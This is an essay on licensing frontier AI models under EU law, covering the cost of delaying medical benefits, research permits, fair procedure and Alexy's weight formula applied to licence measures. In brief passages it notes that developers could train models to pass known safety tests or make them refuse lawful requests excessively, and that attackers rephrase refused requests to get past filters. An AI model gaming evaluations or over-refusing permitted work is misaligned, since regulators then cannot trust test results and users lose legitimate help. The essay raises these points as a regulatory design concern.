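If frontier models help to find medicines or diagnose disease, delaying them may lead to deaths. Those deaths belong in the assessment alongside the lives that a licence might save. Nobody can identify the patients in advance, but the same is true of the victims of a future attack, so a government that counts those victims must also count the patients.

It is hard to say how many there would be. Breast cancer screening is one of the best-tested medical uses of AI. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers than standard screening and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. This is good evidence that medical AI can be valuable. But the hospitals used a specialised system, and the four measures in the running example apply to frontier models, so the trial does little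 to show that a frontier licence would delay medical AI.

A court could estimate the harm from licensing with the same method it would use for catastrophe. If a new frontier model would save 2,000 lives a year in the EU once hospitals used it, a six-week wait that delayed the whole benefit by six weeks would lead to about 230 deaths. If older models could already save nine in ten of those patients, the number would fall to about 23. It might fall to zero if hospitals needed a year to test the model and could start while the authority was still deciding. A permanent capability limit could lead to far more deaths, because patients might never get the benefit.

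Patients would struggle to bring a legal claim over this loss. In *Hristozov v Bulgaria* (2012), ten cancer patients sought an experimental drug that no country had authorised. The Strasbourg court found no violation of the right to life, and by four votes to three no violation of the right to private life, because states have wide discretion in regulating unauthorised medicines. If patients have no right to a particular experimental drug, they are unlikely to have a right to a particular AI model.

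Patients' interests still count when someone else challenges the law. Article 35 of the Charter requires a high level of health protection in all EU policies, and the General Court annulled most of the restrictions on BASF's insecticide because the Commission had not assessed their impact. A legislator should therefore estimate a model's medical benefits as carefully as its dangers, and explain how long the licence would delay those benefits. The court can then subtract the lives lost to the delay from the lives protected, and compare the result with the burden on developers, researchers and users. It should not count the same deaths again as part of that burden.

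Both estimates will be uncertain, and the legislator must apply the same standard of proof to each. If it accepts a plausible but untested route to a biological attack, it should also accept a plausible but untested route to a new antibiotic. If it requires clinical trials before counting any medical benefit, a developer can demand equally direct evidence of the danger. Severity can still justify treating them differently, because under Kalkar the state may act on weaker evidence when the possible harm is much larger. The legislator should then say openly that it is giving more weight to a small chance of losing millions of lives than to a better chance of saving thousands.

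## Licence conditions that lighten the burden on rights

A licensing law can often restrict rights less and still serve its aim. Drafters should look for less restrictive versions before a challenger proposes one at the necessity stage. But many of these versions give up some protection, so a court would not count them as equally effective alternatives. For each choice, drafters should note in the preparatory record whose burden it reduces, by roughly how much, and which dangerous case the law might now miss.

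### Research permits with risk classes and deadlines

Under the European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), scientists need a permit for an animal experiment. The permit lasts up to five years, and a change to the project needs new approval only if it may harm the animals' welfare.

*Directive 2009/41/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), which covers genetically modified micro-organisms in closed facilities, adjusts the procedure to the risk. The laboratory assesses its planned work and assigns it to one of four classes, from negligible risk (class 1) to high risk (class 4).

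| Type of work | What the laboratory needs | Longest wait | If the authority misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal experiments | Authorisation for each project | 40 working days, plus one extension of up to 15 | The project may not begin |
| Micro-organisms, class 1 | One notification for the premises | None | Not applicable |
| Micro-organisms, class 2 | Notification | 45 days, or none if the premises already handle class 2 or higher | The work may begin |
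| Micro-organisms, classes 3 and 4 | Written consent | 90 days, or 45 if the premises already handle class 3 or higher | The work may not begin |

A training licence could use similar classes. Suppose a laboratory plans three runs a year above 10^26 operations. If it needs a separate 30-day decision for each, it waits 90 days a year. If the authority instead approves the laboratory once, in 45 days, and lets lower-risk runs begin on notification, the laboratory waits 45 days in the first year and none after that. Academic groups would gain the most because their grants are short.

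In exchange, the authority no longer examines every run and has to trust the laboratory's classification. The rules on micro-organisms limit the risk of misclassification by requiring the stricter precautions when in doubt, unless the authority agrees that the evidence supports milder ones. Classification is harder for AI because a developer, unlike a biologist modifying a known organism, may not know which abilities will appear during training. A permit should therefore require tests at fixed points in the run, and a pause if the model reaches a result stated in the permit.

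A legislature can also start with strict rules and relax them later. According to the Belgian Biosafety Server's *EU Regulatory Framework*, the 2009 directive has shorter notification periods than the original 1990 directive and allows exemptions for micro-organisms that meet defined criteria.

### Exceptions for basic research and public information

Export law exempts some research from permits. Regulation 2021/821 controls exports of dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. It exempts "basic scientific research" and information "in the public domain" from its controls on technology, as did the regulation that the Dutch government applied to the H5N1 manuscript.

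Exempt researchers neither apply for a licence nor wait for one, but few can be sure that they qualify. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and Eu Export Regulations*, explains that the Dutch district court read the exceptions for basic research and public information narrowly, because it saw preventing the spread of weapons as the regulation's priority. The court held that creating an airborne virus was a practical goal and that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic. It also held that the findings were not yet public, because the team had gone beyond known methods by selecting and detailing the necessary mutations. The appeal court later annulled the ruling.

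The exception for basic research would be a poor model for the publication limit, since many AI papers are both basic and applied. The exception for public information is more useful, because it ends a restriction once secrecy no longer achieves anything. It still needs careful wording because, as Enemark points out, a publication can make scattered information much easier to use by collecting and explaining it. A drafter could exempt the repetition of any published method but still require permission for new instructions that make the method substantially more effective, though attackers could then benefit from clear summaries of known work.

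Uncertainty also burdens individuals more than institutions. The University of Limerick (2024) tells its staff and students that the Charter does not exempt them from export controls, and that the researcher is primarily responsible for complying. The authority could reduce this burden by ruling within ten working days on whether a manuscript needs permission, and by promising not to penalise anyone who relies on the ruling.

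### Independent advice from the start of a project

After the H5N1 dispute, the Dutch government asked the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) who should assess such research. KNAW's *Improving biosecurity* (2013) proposed an advisory committee of five to seven permanent members, including life scientists and security experts but no ministry staff. The committee would be part of the Health Council, an independent adviser to the Dutch government and parliament. Researchers, their institutions and their funders could ask for confidential advice before a project began or its results were published.

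The committee could accept the work, recommend conditions, or advise against doing it or publishing it in full. Researchers could ask it once to reconsider, and could then ignore the advice. If they ignored it, the committee would approach their employer. It could inform the government only if that failed too, and only after giving everyone involved two weeks' notice.

In October 2015 the government declined to set up a new body. Two of its members told the lower house of parliament, in a letter that appears in the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2015), that such a body would add nothing for the time being, because researchers could consult the safety officers at their own institutions, the public Biosecurity Office and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. But they conceded that an export licence becomes relevant only at the end of a project and involves no early assessment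 of risk.

Koos van der Bruggen, former deputy secretary of the KNAW committee behind the proposal, objected in Arms Control Law that both government offices lacked independence. Erasmus Magazine's *No advisory committee for ‘dangerous’ research* reports that the Netherlands received no applications for export permits for scientific publications in 2014 or 2015. The government could read this as proof that hardly anybody needed a committee, but researchers might equally have avoided the subject or not known they had to apply.

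An AI version of KNAW's model would help small research groups most. A team that learned in its first month that it could publish only part of its method could choose a different experiment, instead of discovering the problem at the end of a three-year grant. The team would need some assurance that the authority would follow the advice unless the results differed from what the team had described. Because KNAW's model is voluntary, it cannot stop a team determined to publish a dangerous method. An AI version could therefore supplement the publication limit, but could replace it only where the danger is small.

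The committee should also cover the whole EU. KNAW feared that purely Dutch rules might put Dutch scientists at a disadvantage, and mentioned that Danish researchers were already worried about Denmark's relatively strict rules. *Improving Biosecurity* (van 't Hoog, 2016) reports that the two countries still regulated such research differently.

### Release to selected readers

When full publication seems too dangerous, the authority can allow release to a limited group. Enemark proposes a "permit for targeted export" with five steps:

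1. The government lets the researchers send their manuscript to a foreign journal for peer review only.
2. The journal confirms that the work is scientifically sound.
3. If the government, after consulting experts, still considers general publication too risky, the researchers list the people outside the EU who should receive the findings for the sake of public health.
4. The government issues a permit for everyone on the list and pays for the transfer.
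5. It sends the findings and the list of recipients to all states that belong to the Biological Weapons Convention.

*A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts an earlier plan by the American advisory board to have details removed from the H5N1 papers but made available to authorised researchers. Enemark quotes the editor of *Science* complaining that no mechanism existed for getting the details to the scientists and health officials who needed them.

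Enemark considers his permit proportionate because it restricts researchers less than a refusal would and still prevents the widest distribution. He accepts that recipients might pass the findings on. He expects authors to lose some of the career benefit of publishing in a famous journal, and suggests that public funders should accept targeted release as sufficient.

The risk of a leak depends on the length of the list. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is 1 − 0.99^*n*. That is about 10% for ten recipients and 63% for 100. Fouchier thought that he could have shared his H5N1 findings with perhaps 1,000 experts, and at that number a leak would be almost certain. (The 1% is invented.)

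Model weights allow a safer arrangement, because outside researchers can test them on the developer's servers without copying the file. A training method can't be protected this way, since anyone who has read it can repeat it. Enemark's fifth step would also suit AI badly. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have promised not to develop biological weapons, but no comparable treaty binds the governments that would receive a dangerous training method.

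Recipients may also be subject to their own country's export rules. According to *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis*, an article on horsepox research, people in the United States need a licence even to discuss research that is not publicly available with someone abroad. An American on the European list might therefore need a second permit before talking to a Canadian on the same list.

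### Restricting a function instead of a model

For freedom of expression, the most useful change is to narrow what the law restricts. The capability limit could forbid providers to offer the public help with planning an attack on a power grid, instead of banning any model that can provide it. Everyone could use the rest of the model, and vetted users, such as grid operators testing their own defences, could use the restricted function.

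Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of which seek help with an attack. A filter that catches 95% of the attack requests and wrongly refuses 0.1% of the lawful ones would block 95 attack requests and about 10,000 lawful requests a day. A ban on the model would block all 100 attack requests and nearly 10 million lawful ones. Compared with a ban, the filter reduces the burden on lawful users by 99.9% but lets five attack requests through, and the real number would be higher because attackers will rephrase refused requests. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much usable help the successful attackers get.

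A licence should limit both dangerous answers and unjustified refusals. If the authority tests only for dangerous answers, developers can pass by making their models refuse too much. A second test could measure how often models refuse lawful questions from engineers, journalists and novelists. Users should also be able to contest a refusal. The Court of Justice gave weight to similar safeguards when it upheld the EU's rules on upload filters.

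This solution works only while the provider controls the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the filter. An open-weight developer would have to keep the ability out of the model itself, for example by leaving certain material out of the training data. The authority would have to test how easily someone could restore the ability.

### Deadlines, criteria, transition and secrets

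Short deadlines save businesses the most, because delay is the largest cost of licensing. Under the earlier assumptions for a frontier model, cutting the wait for a market licence from six months to six weeks preserves €92 million of the developer's profit. A developer that can submit documents during training saves more, because the review overlaps with its other work. The authority then has less time with the finished model, but it should still run its most important tests on that version.

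A deadline protects applicants much less if the authority can pause it. The directive on micro-organisms excludes from its deadline all the time an authority spends waiting for further information. The European Union's rules on animal experiments protect applicants better, because they allow only one extension, which the authority must justify before the first period ends. But that period still begins only when the application is complete, so a frontier AI law should list the required documents.

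The law must also settle what happens when the authority misses its deadline. If silence counts as permission, the public rather than the developer bears the risk of an understaffed office. That may be tolerable for a model that the provider can switch off, but hardly for weights that nobody can recall. The ordinary remedy for delay is slow because, under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an applicant must first call on an EU body to act and can sue only if the body has not defined its position within two months. Two months is a sixth of the commercial life of a model that stays competitive for a year.

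Precise criteria spare developers guesswork, and *AGET Iraklis* makes them advisable anyway. But a developer who knows the test can train its model to pass without making the model safer. The authority can reduce this risk by publishing what it measures and the required score, while keeping the test questions secret.

Transition periods mainly protect companies whose models are already on sale, and their customers. Until the start of 2018, the rules on animal experiments exempted projects that authorities had approved before 2013. Five years would cover several generations of frontier models, so 12 months would be more sensible. A dangerous model might stay on sale during that year, and some developers would hurry to launch before the law took effect. The legislature could limit both problems by keeping the Commission's present powers to have models withdrawn, and by applying the transition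 period only to models launched before the Commission published its proposal.

Protecting secrets reduces the risk that a licence application helps competitors. Under the directive on micro-organisms, applicants can mark information as confidential if they can justify it, but the authority decides. The class of risk, the containment measures and the evaluation of foreseeable harm must stay public. A frontier law could similarly keep training methods confidential and test results public. Inspectors should also examine model weights on the developer's premises where they can, because an office with copies of every frontier model would attract thieves. However, inspecting on site makes manipulation easier, because inspectors depend partly on the developer's equipment.

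### Fair procedure

Article 41 of the Charter entitles people and companies to have EU bodies handle their affairs impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time. They have the right to be heard before a decision that would harm them, to see their file and to receive reasons. When national authorities apply EU law, its general principles require them to observe similar guarantees. Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy before an independent court.

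These guarantees matter more when an authority has wide technical discretion. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope free of customs duty. The Commission refused because it believed a European company made an equivalent instrument. The Court of Justice declared the decision invalid because nothing showed that the Commission's experts had the necessary technical knowledge, the university had had no chance to explain its needs to them, and the Commission had given inadequate reasons. A frontier authority would also risk having its decisions declared invalid if nobody on its expert panel had ever trained a large model.

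The Strasbourg court derives similar requirements from freedom of expression. In *Glas Nadezhda v Bulgaria* (2007), a company applied to run a Christian radio station in Sofia. The broadcasting authority refused, stating only that the application did not meet, or only partly met, several of its criteria. It held no public hearing and withheld its minutes despite a court order, and the Bulgarian courts declined to review how the authority had used its discretion. The Strasbourg court found violations of Article 10 and of the right to an effective remedy. Although the authority's criteria were published, nobody could check how it had applied them.

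Moldova won in *NIT v Moldova* (2022), even though its broadcasting authority had revoked a television channel's licence for repeatedly biased news. The authority had tried milder penalties first. The channel could present its case, courts reviewed the revocation, and the channel could apply for a new licence after a year. A frontier AI authority that followed the same steps would be in a strong position to defend withdrawing a licence.

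When a danger is too urgent to wait for a hearing, the authority could suspend a model at once and hear the developer within a few days, much as the EU freezes suspects' assets before hearing them. If the authority relied on secret intelligence, it would still have to disclose the essence of its grounds, which the Court of Justice required in *ZZ* (2013) even where state security was at stake.

An applicant who is refused a licence also needs a quick ruling, because judges can suspend the refusal but this does not grant the licence. A specialised board of appeal could decide sooner than a court. The European Chemicals Agency has such a board, with legally and technically qualified members, and applicants can challenge its rulings in the General Court.

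### How an exemption can fail in practice

Suppose the frontier regulation exempts universities from the training licence but forbids computing companies to supply any run above 10^26 operations without a licence number. A group of universities that wants to rent chips for such a run needs no licence, so it has no number to give, and the computing company cannot legally supply the run despite the exemption.

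A computing company might refuse to serve exempt customers even if the law allowed it. If its turnover is €50 billion and the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, a mistake could cost it €1.5 billion, while the training run would bring in about €139 million. Refusing is therefore the sensible decision unless the company can easily confirm that the customer is exempt. A court would take this into account, because the Strasbourg court has held since *Airey v Ireland* (1979) that the Convention protects practical and effective rights, not "theoretical or illusory" ones.

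An exemption can fail in a similar way if it defines the exempt group too narrowly. KNAW (2025) criticised a Dutch bill whose definition of "knowledge institution" left out bodies such as state research institutes, and called the limit seemingly arbitrary because the government had not explained it. An exemption for "universities" would exclude an independent institute that studies AI safety.

People may also fail to use an exemption because they cannot tell whether it applies. *COVID-19, SARS-CoV-2, and Export Controls* describes such confusion about the coronavirus during the pandemic, and recommends clear guidance and a fast track for any licences still needed.

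### One clause before and after

A first draft of the training licence might read:

> Nobody may begin a training run of more than 10^26 operations in the Union without the authority's permission. The authority may refuse permission if the public interest requires it. Universities are exempt. Computing providers may not supply a run that has no licence number.

A redraft could keep the control over dangerous runs and lighten the rest:

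> 1. A developer needs a permit before it begins a training run of more than 10^26 operations in the Union, except under paragraph 5.
> 2. The authority shall grant the permit if the run meets the security and testing standards that Annex I sets for its risk class. If the authority refuses, it shall name the standard that the run does not meet and explain why.
> 3. The authority shall decide within 30 days of receiving the documents listed in Annex II. It may extend this period once, by up to 15 days, if it gives the developer its reasons before the 30 days end. If it misses the deadline, a lower-risk run may begin.
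> 4. Before refusing, the authority shall send the developer its draft reasons and allow ten days for a reply. The developer may appeal against a refusal to the board of appeal, which shall decide within 30 days.
> 5. A developer whose laboratory the authority has approved may begin a lower-risk run for scientific research once it notifies the authority. A run qualifies if it follows a written research plan and the developer undertakes to publish the findings, subject to the publication limit.
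> 6. The authority shall issue a confirmation number as soon as a run may lawfully begin. A computing provider that has checked this number may supply the run and is not liable for the developer's breaches unless it knew of them.

Under the redraft, a research group with an approved laboratory could begin a lower-risk run almost at once. A company would wait at most 45 days to begin a lower-risk commercial run. No higher-risk run could begin without a decision. Paragraph 5 covers universities, independent institutes and company teams, because it depends on the work, not the employer.

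The computing company would no longer have a legal reason to refuse the group, though it could still prefer other customers. Forcing the company to sell would restrict its own freedom to conduct a business, so governments might have to offer time on public supercomputers instead.

The redraft gives up some protection in return. A laboratory could classify a dangerous run as lower-risk, and the authority might learn of the mistake only after training had begun. Annex I would therefore have to require the tests and pauses described above. A developer might also describe a commercial project as research to avoid the wait, but it would still need a market licence before selling the model.

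## Weighing the rights against the aim, with worked examples

A court needs to balance a right against the aim only when no milder measure would achieve the aim equally well. In *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy gives the example of a German ban on puffed-rice Easter rabbits, which customers might have mistaken for chocolate. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the ban because a label would have protected customers equally well, so it did not have to weigh their interests against the manufacturers'. A training licence without a research permit would fail in the same way if adding the permit did not reduce safety. If adding it did reduce safety, a court would have to decide whether the stricter version's extra protection justified the extra burden.

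### What the essence guarantee rules out before weighing

If a measure removed the essence of a Charter right, the review would end before any weighing. None of the four measures in the running example clearly does this. Developers could still sell other models. The capability limit would stop scientists from experimenting in one field but leave the rest of AI research open to them. Under the publication limit, authors could still write about any subject as long as they left out the weights and the listed methods.

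The rules on enforcement and appeals are more likely to cause legal problems. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court of Justice found that storing data about who had contacted whom did not affect the essence of the right to private life, because the directive gave no access to the content of the communications. In *Schrems*, it found that general access to content did compromise the essence of that right. An authority that collected the names of computing customers and their hours of chip use would therefore probably respect the essence of their privacy, but one that could read everything they stored or computed might not.

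The Court also held in *Schrems* that a law violates the essence of Article 47, the right to an effective remedy, if it gives people no legal means of seeing or correcting data about themselves. A frontier AI regulation that ruled out any appeal against a licence refusal would invite the same objection, that it violates the essence of a right. So would a publication limit that covered opinions, for example by forbidding engineers to criticise the list of restricted methods.

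Some scholars would rely on a guaranteed minimum of this kind instead of balancing. Alexy objects that a trivial reason could then justify a serious restriction, as long as the minimum was left intact. In EU law, Article 52(1) requires a measure both to respect the essence of the right and to be proportionate.

### How courts weigh in words

Courts normally balance rights against aims in a few sentences and without numbers. In 1997, the German Federal Constitutional Court regarded a duty to print health warnings on cigarette packets as a minor burden on the manufacturers' freedom of occupation. It compared this burden with the great health risks of smoking and called the result "obvious". Alexy (2003), in *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality*, adds that a ban on all tobacco products would have been a serious burden, so one can at least tell light burdens from serious ones.

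He also discusses a harder case from 1992, in which nobody could measure the interests in money or deaths. The satirical magazine *Titanic* had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A court in Düsseldorf ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court regarded the award as a serious burden on freedom of expression because it might make the magazine more cautious. The first phrase was part of a running joke in which the magazine gave many people such labels, so it harmed the officer moderately at most and could not justify the award. The second was humiliating and harmed him seriously, and the Constitutional Court saw no error in the decision to compensate him for it.

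In both examples, the importance of the aim depends on what would happen without the restriction. The officer would have had no redress for being called a "cripple" in print, and without a frontier licence, the EU would face whatever danger remained under the AI Act alone.

### The weight formula

Alexy turned this way of reasoning into a formula, which makes it easier to see where two people who weigh the same case disagree. In the version from Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, it has three factors on each side:

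W = (I1 × A1 × R1) / (I2 × A2 × R2)

The top line belongs to the right and the bottom line to the aim. I1 is the seriousness of the burden on the right, and I2 is the importance of the aim in the case at hand. A1 and A2 are abstract weights, meaning how much the right and the aim count in general, before anyone looks at the facts. R1 and R2 stand for the reliability of the factual premises on each side. (Alexy writes the abstract weight as W too, but a separate letter avoids confusion.)

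| Score | Seriousness or importance (I) | Abstract weight (A) | Reliability (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Serious | High | Not used |
| 2 | Moderate | Medium | Not used |
| 1 | Light | Low | Reliable |
| 1/2 | Not used | Not used | Plausible |
| 1/4 | Not used | Not used | Not evidently false |

If W is above 1, the right prevails and the restriction is disproportionate. If it is below 1, the aim prevails. At exactly 1, the legislator may choose. The article *Una vez más* criticises the formula's arithmetic because the rules behind it only limit the legislator's discretion and do not rank the permitted outcomes. A result below 1 therefore permits the EU to adopt the licence but does not require it to.

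The scores double at each step because Alexy thinks a right should be harder to override as the burden on it grows. His example is a life sentence for dropping a cigar stub in the street. On a finer scale with nine steps, doubling gives liberty a concrete weight of 256 in that case, whereas numbering the steps from 1 to 9 and subtracting one score from the other gives it only 8.

The formula includes reliability because of a second rule, which Alexy calls the epistemic law of balancing: the more heavily a measure burdens a right, the more certain the premises behind the measure must be. Those premises include both that the danger exists and that the measure will work. A government can't claim full reliability if it has excellent evidence that models can help attackers but none that its licence would stop them.

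### Three measures with scores

Every input below is an assumption. The aim gets 4 for importance, because the harm would be mass death, and 4 for abstract weight, because it protects life. It gets 1/4 for reliability, because the evidence for that harm is still indirect. The aim's score is therefore 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4.

The claim that licensing restricts these rights gets full reliability, because a rule that forbids something certainly restricts those who want to do it. The freedom to conduct a business has the lowest abstract weight, in line with the Court's lenient review under Article 16. Freedom of science has a middle weight, and freedom of expression has the highest.

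| Measure and right | Seriousness (assumed) | Abstract weight (assumed) | Reliability (assumed) | Score of the right | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market licence against business | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Training licence without a research permit against science | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Training licence with a workable permit against science | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Publication limit against expression | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 | 4 |

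On these assumptions, the market licence and the training licence with a permit are proportionate, and the other two measures are not. Better evidence would change some of these results, because the aim's score would rise to 8 if its reliability were 1/2 and to 16 at full reliability.

| Measure and right | W at reliability 1/4 | W at reliability 1/2 | W at reliability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market licence against business | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
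| Training licence without a research permit against science | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Training licence with a workable permit against science | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Publication limit against expression | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The training licence without a permit is the only measure whose result reverses completely. It is disproportionate on weak evidence, a matter of choice on plausible evidence, and proportionate on reliable evidence. The publication limit is disproportionate until the evidence is fully reliable, and even then its result only reaches 1. The other two results stay below 1 at all three levels of evidence.

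A workable permit lowers the score of the right from 8 to 2, which helps the legislator as much as raising the score of the evidence from 1/4 to 1. The permit is also much easier to arrange, because the legislator can write it into the law this year but cannot order scientists to settle how dangerous the models are.

Narrowing the publication limit has a similar effect. If authors could report their findings and had to withhold only the settings needed to repeat a method, the burden might fall from 4 to 1. The right's score would then be 4 and W would be 1, even on the weakest evidence. Model weights need a separate calculation because courts may regard withholding them as less serious than suppressing an article. If that burden scores 2, and the evidence rises to 1/2 because nobody can take back published weights, W is 8 / 8 = 1.

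### The assumptions that decide the result

The abstract weights are the easiest inputs to dispute. Alexy writes that many constitutional principles do not differ in abstract weight, although he says the right to life, for example, has more than the general freedom of action. If all the abstract weights above were equal, they would cancel out. The market licence would then score 2 / (4 × 1/4) = 2, so it would be disproportionate on the weakest evidence.

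That result therefore depends on the assumption that life counts for more than business, which few people would deny, though they may disagree about how much more. If business is weighted 2 instead of 1, W is exactly 1 and the legislator may still choose. Neves, who rejects the view that the freedom to conduct a business is a lesser right, could accept that life weighs more and still object to a ratio of four to one.

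The formula can also be used to work out what judges must have assumed in reaching a decision. In its cannabis decision, the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld a criminal ban although it regarded the legislature's premises about the danger as only "maintainable", which corresponds to 1/2 in the formula. Alexy treats the abstract weights as equal and the burden on the user's liberty as certain. Even a top score for public health then gives the aim only 4 × 1/2 = 2, so the ban can be proportionate only if it burdens liberty no more than moderately. Someone who thinks the threat of criminal punishment is a serious burden can therefore challenge the decision on that premise.

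A challenger could do the same with a frontier law. Suppose the Court of Justice upheld the publication limit and called the evidence plausible. Even with its other two values at the maximum, the aim would score 4 × 4 × 1/2 = 8. If expression has an abstract weight of 4, the judges must have regarded the limit as a moderate burden at most, and the challenger could ask them to explain why.

### Extinction scores no higher than a grave insult

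The importance of the aim cannot exceed 4 on this scale. Human extinction gets a 4, and so does the harm to the officer whom *Titanic* called a "cripple". The higher abstract weight of life makes up some of the difference, but it applies equally to a single death, so preventing a fatal bus crash would get the same score as preventing human extinction.

Alexy's nine-step scale helps a little. It divides each of the three grades into three, so a serious harm can be less serious (64), moderately serious (128) or very serious (256). If the methane explosion in Ümraniye, which killed 39 people, is graded 64 and extinction is graded 256, extinction counts four times as much, although it would kill about 200 million times as many people. Adding more grades will not solve this, because people have to understand the grades they argue about, and Alexy asks what anyone could mean by a burden that was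 "seriously slightly moderate".

A finer scale can also reverse a result without any new facts. If extinction gets 256 and the refusal of a scientific training run gets 64, with the other inputs as before, the training licence without a permit has a W of (64 × 2 × 1) / (256 × 4 × 1/4) = 0.5, compared with 2 on the three-step scale. Both scales class the refusal and extinction as serious, but only the finer one gives them different values. Anyone who presents a score should therefore say which scale it uses, and try the other one.

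A more limited change would add one step, worth 8, for threats to the survival of a whole population. On the weakest evidence, raising the aim's score from 4 to 8 would have the same effect as improving the evidence from 1/4 to 1/2. This matches the Kalkar decision on nuclear power, in which very grave harm made up for a low probability. The step would have to be part of the method before anyone scored a particular law, because otherwise any government could claim an 8 for its own aim.

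### Expected deaths outweigh almost everything

Multiplying deaths by probability avoids the cap but has the opposite fault. A 0.1% chance of killing 450 million people, roughly the population of the EU, counts as 450,000 deaths. Compared with that many deaths, banning publication in a whole field of research or reading everyone's e-mail would seem a small sacrifice if it removed the risk.

The result of the calculation also depends too little on the evidence. If a life is valued at €3 million, as an economist might value it when assessing a road safety scheme, the expected loss is €1.35 trillion. A six-week wait for the market licence costs the developer in the running example €28 million and the businesses that depend on the model another €50 million. The expected loss is about 17,000 times that total. If the probability were one in ten million instead of 0.1%, the expected loss would fall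 to 45 deaths, or €135 million, which is still more than the cost. A challenger could therefore prove that the government had exaggerated the probability ten-thousandfold and would still lose.

This assumes that the licence removes the whole risk, which is unlikely. But under the original estimate, removing only 1% of the risk would still prevent 4,500 expected deaths, a benefit of €13.5 billion.

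The weight formula reduces the aim's score when the evidence for a probability is weak, whereas an expected-value calculation gives a guess of 0.1% the same effect as a rate of 0.1% measured over decades.

Expected values are more helpful for comparing two versions of a law. If one version removes 30% of the risk and a milder one removes 28%, the milder version keeps about 93% of the benefit. This holds whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or one in ten million, because that chance scales both benefits equally. The legislator still has to estimate the two percentages, but can do so by studying which dangerous projects each version would catch, without first settling the dispute over how likely a catastrophe is.

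### Adding up burdens on several rights

Each calculation so far has compared one right with the aim, but a single measure may burden several rights. Alexy notes that the formula needs to be elaborated when more than two principles are involved. An obvious extension is to score each right and add the scores.

The capability limit shows why adding the burdens on different rights can matter. Developers permanently lose a product, researchers lose experiments that nothing can replace, and users lose a model they would have used to find and exchange information. These are different losses, mostly to different people. If we assume a serious burden on business (4 × 1 = 4), a serious burden on science (4 × 2 = 8) and a moderate burden on the freedom to receive information (2 × 4 = 8), all with full reliability, the total is 20.

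| Right burdened by the capability limit | W at reliability 1/4 | W at reliability 1/2 | W at reliability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Science | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Receiving information | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All three together | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

If the evidence is fully reliable, the aim outweighs each right on its own but not all three together. A court that hears only a developer's claim under Article 16 may therefore uphold a limit that it would reject if it considered everyone's losses. A challenger should explicitly ask the court to weigh the combined burden, and should provide evidence about each group.

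When the same delay burdens two rights, only the higher score should count. If a university group's 90-day wait to publish a model's weights is a moderate burden, it scores 2 × 4 = 8 for expression and 2 × 2 = 4 for science. Losing a paying customer during the wait adds 1, as a light burden on business. The total is therefore 9, but counting the delay under both expression and science would make it 13.

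The rule against double counting also applies to the aim. An attack on the power grid endangers life, health and public security, but a government that scores each of these separately counts the same victims three times.

Adding burdens together also exposes a weakness of the three-step scale, which has no score for burdens that barely matter. Under the market licence, users have to wait six weeks for a new model and can keep using the old one. Even if this burden is rated as light as possible, it scores 1 × 4 × 1 = 4, because expression has the highest abstract weight. Adding the developer's 2 makes 6, which raises W from 0.5 to 1.5, so the licence would be disproportionate because of a wait that most people would hardly notice.

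On the nine-step scale, a moderate burden on the developer scores 16 and a trivial burden on users scores 1 × 4 = 4, while the aim scores 256 × 4 × 1/4 = 256. W is therefore (16 + 4)/256, or about 0.08. A drafter who wants to add burdens together should use this finer scale. With only three grades, it is safer to compare each right with the aim separately and then describe the combined burden in words.

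The number of people affected belongs in the seriousness score for each right. If 5,000 businesses each suffer a light burden, the score for business might rise from light to moderate. Adding a point for each business instead would make any licence impossible to justify.

### Critics of balancing and Alexy's reply

Alexy sets out two objections by the philosopher Jürgen Habermas in order to answer them. Habermas's first objection is that balancing turns rights into policy goals that compete with other goals, so the "fire wall" around them collapses. He adds that judges have no rational standards for weighing, and therefore do it arbitrarily or out of habit. His second objection is that balancing takes a decision out of the realm of right and wrong, since a court can state the result of weighing values but cannot justify it.

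Alexy answers with the judgments on tobacco and *Titanic*. The German judges gave reasons for calling one burden light and another serious, and anyone can test those reasons. Balancing also gave the magazine some protection, because it did not have to pay for the first insult. In his view, the scores record claims such as "this restriction of expression is serious", which somebody still has to defend with arguments.

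The reply works well for a cigarette warning but is less convincing when the government claims to be preventing extinction, because a right's protection may then depend on where the scale stops. A serious burden on a right with the highest abstract weight scores 16, and on the three-step scale the aim can never score more than that. The ratio for the publication limit therefore cannot fall below 1, however good the evidence becomes. This apparent firewall around freedom of expression depends on a cap that undervalues extinction. If the scale includes the extra step for threats to a whole population, fully reliable evidence lowers the ratio to 16 / 32 = 0.5.

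Stavros Tsakyrakis (2009), in *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?*, calls proportionality a misguided quest for precision and objectivity. In the later essay *Total Freedom*, he grants that it reassures judges who worry about their own legitimacy, but thinks we would be better off without it. According to Kyritsis, his deeper complaint is that proportionality starts from a freedom to do whatever one wants and so misunderstands the moral character of human rights.

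This complaint has some force against the capability limit. One may reasonably doubt that anybody has a right to build a machine that can plan an attack on a power grid, and find it odd to give the builder's disappointment any weight. But the model also translates documents and answers legal questions, and if the whole activity were unprotected, the state would not have to justify the loss of those uses. EU courts would treat the limit as an interference, which makes that loss harder to overlook.

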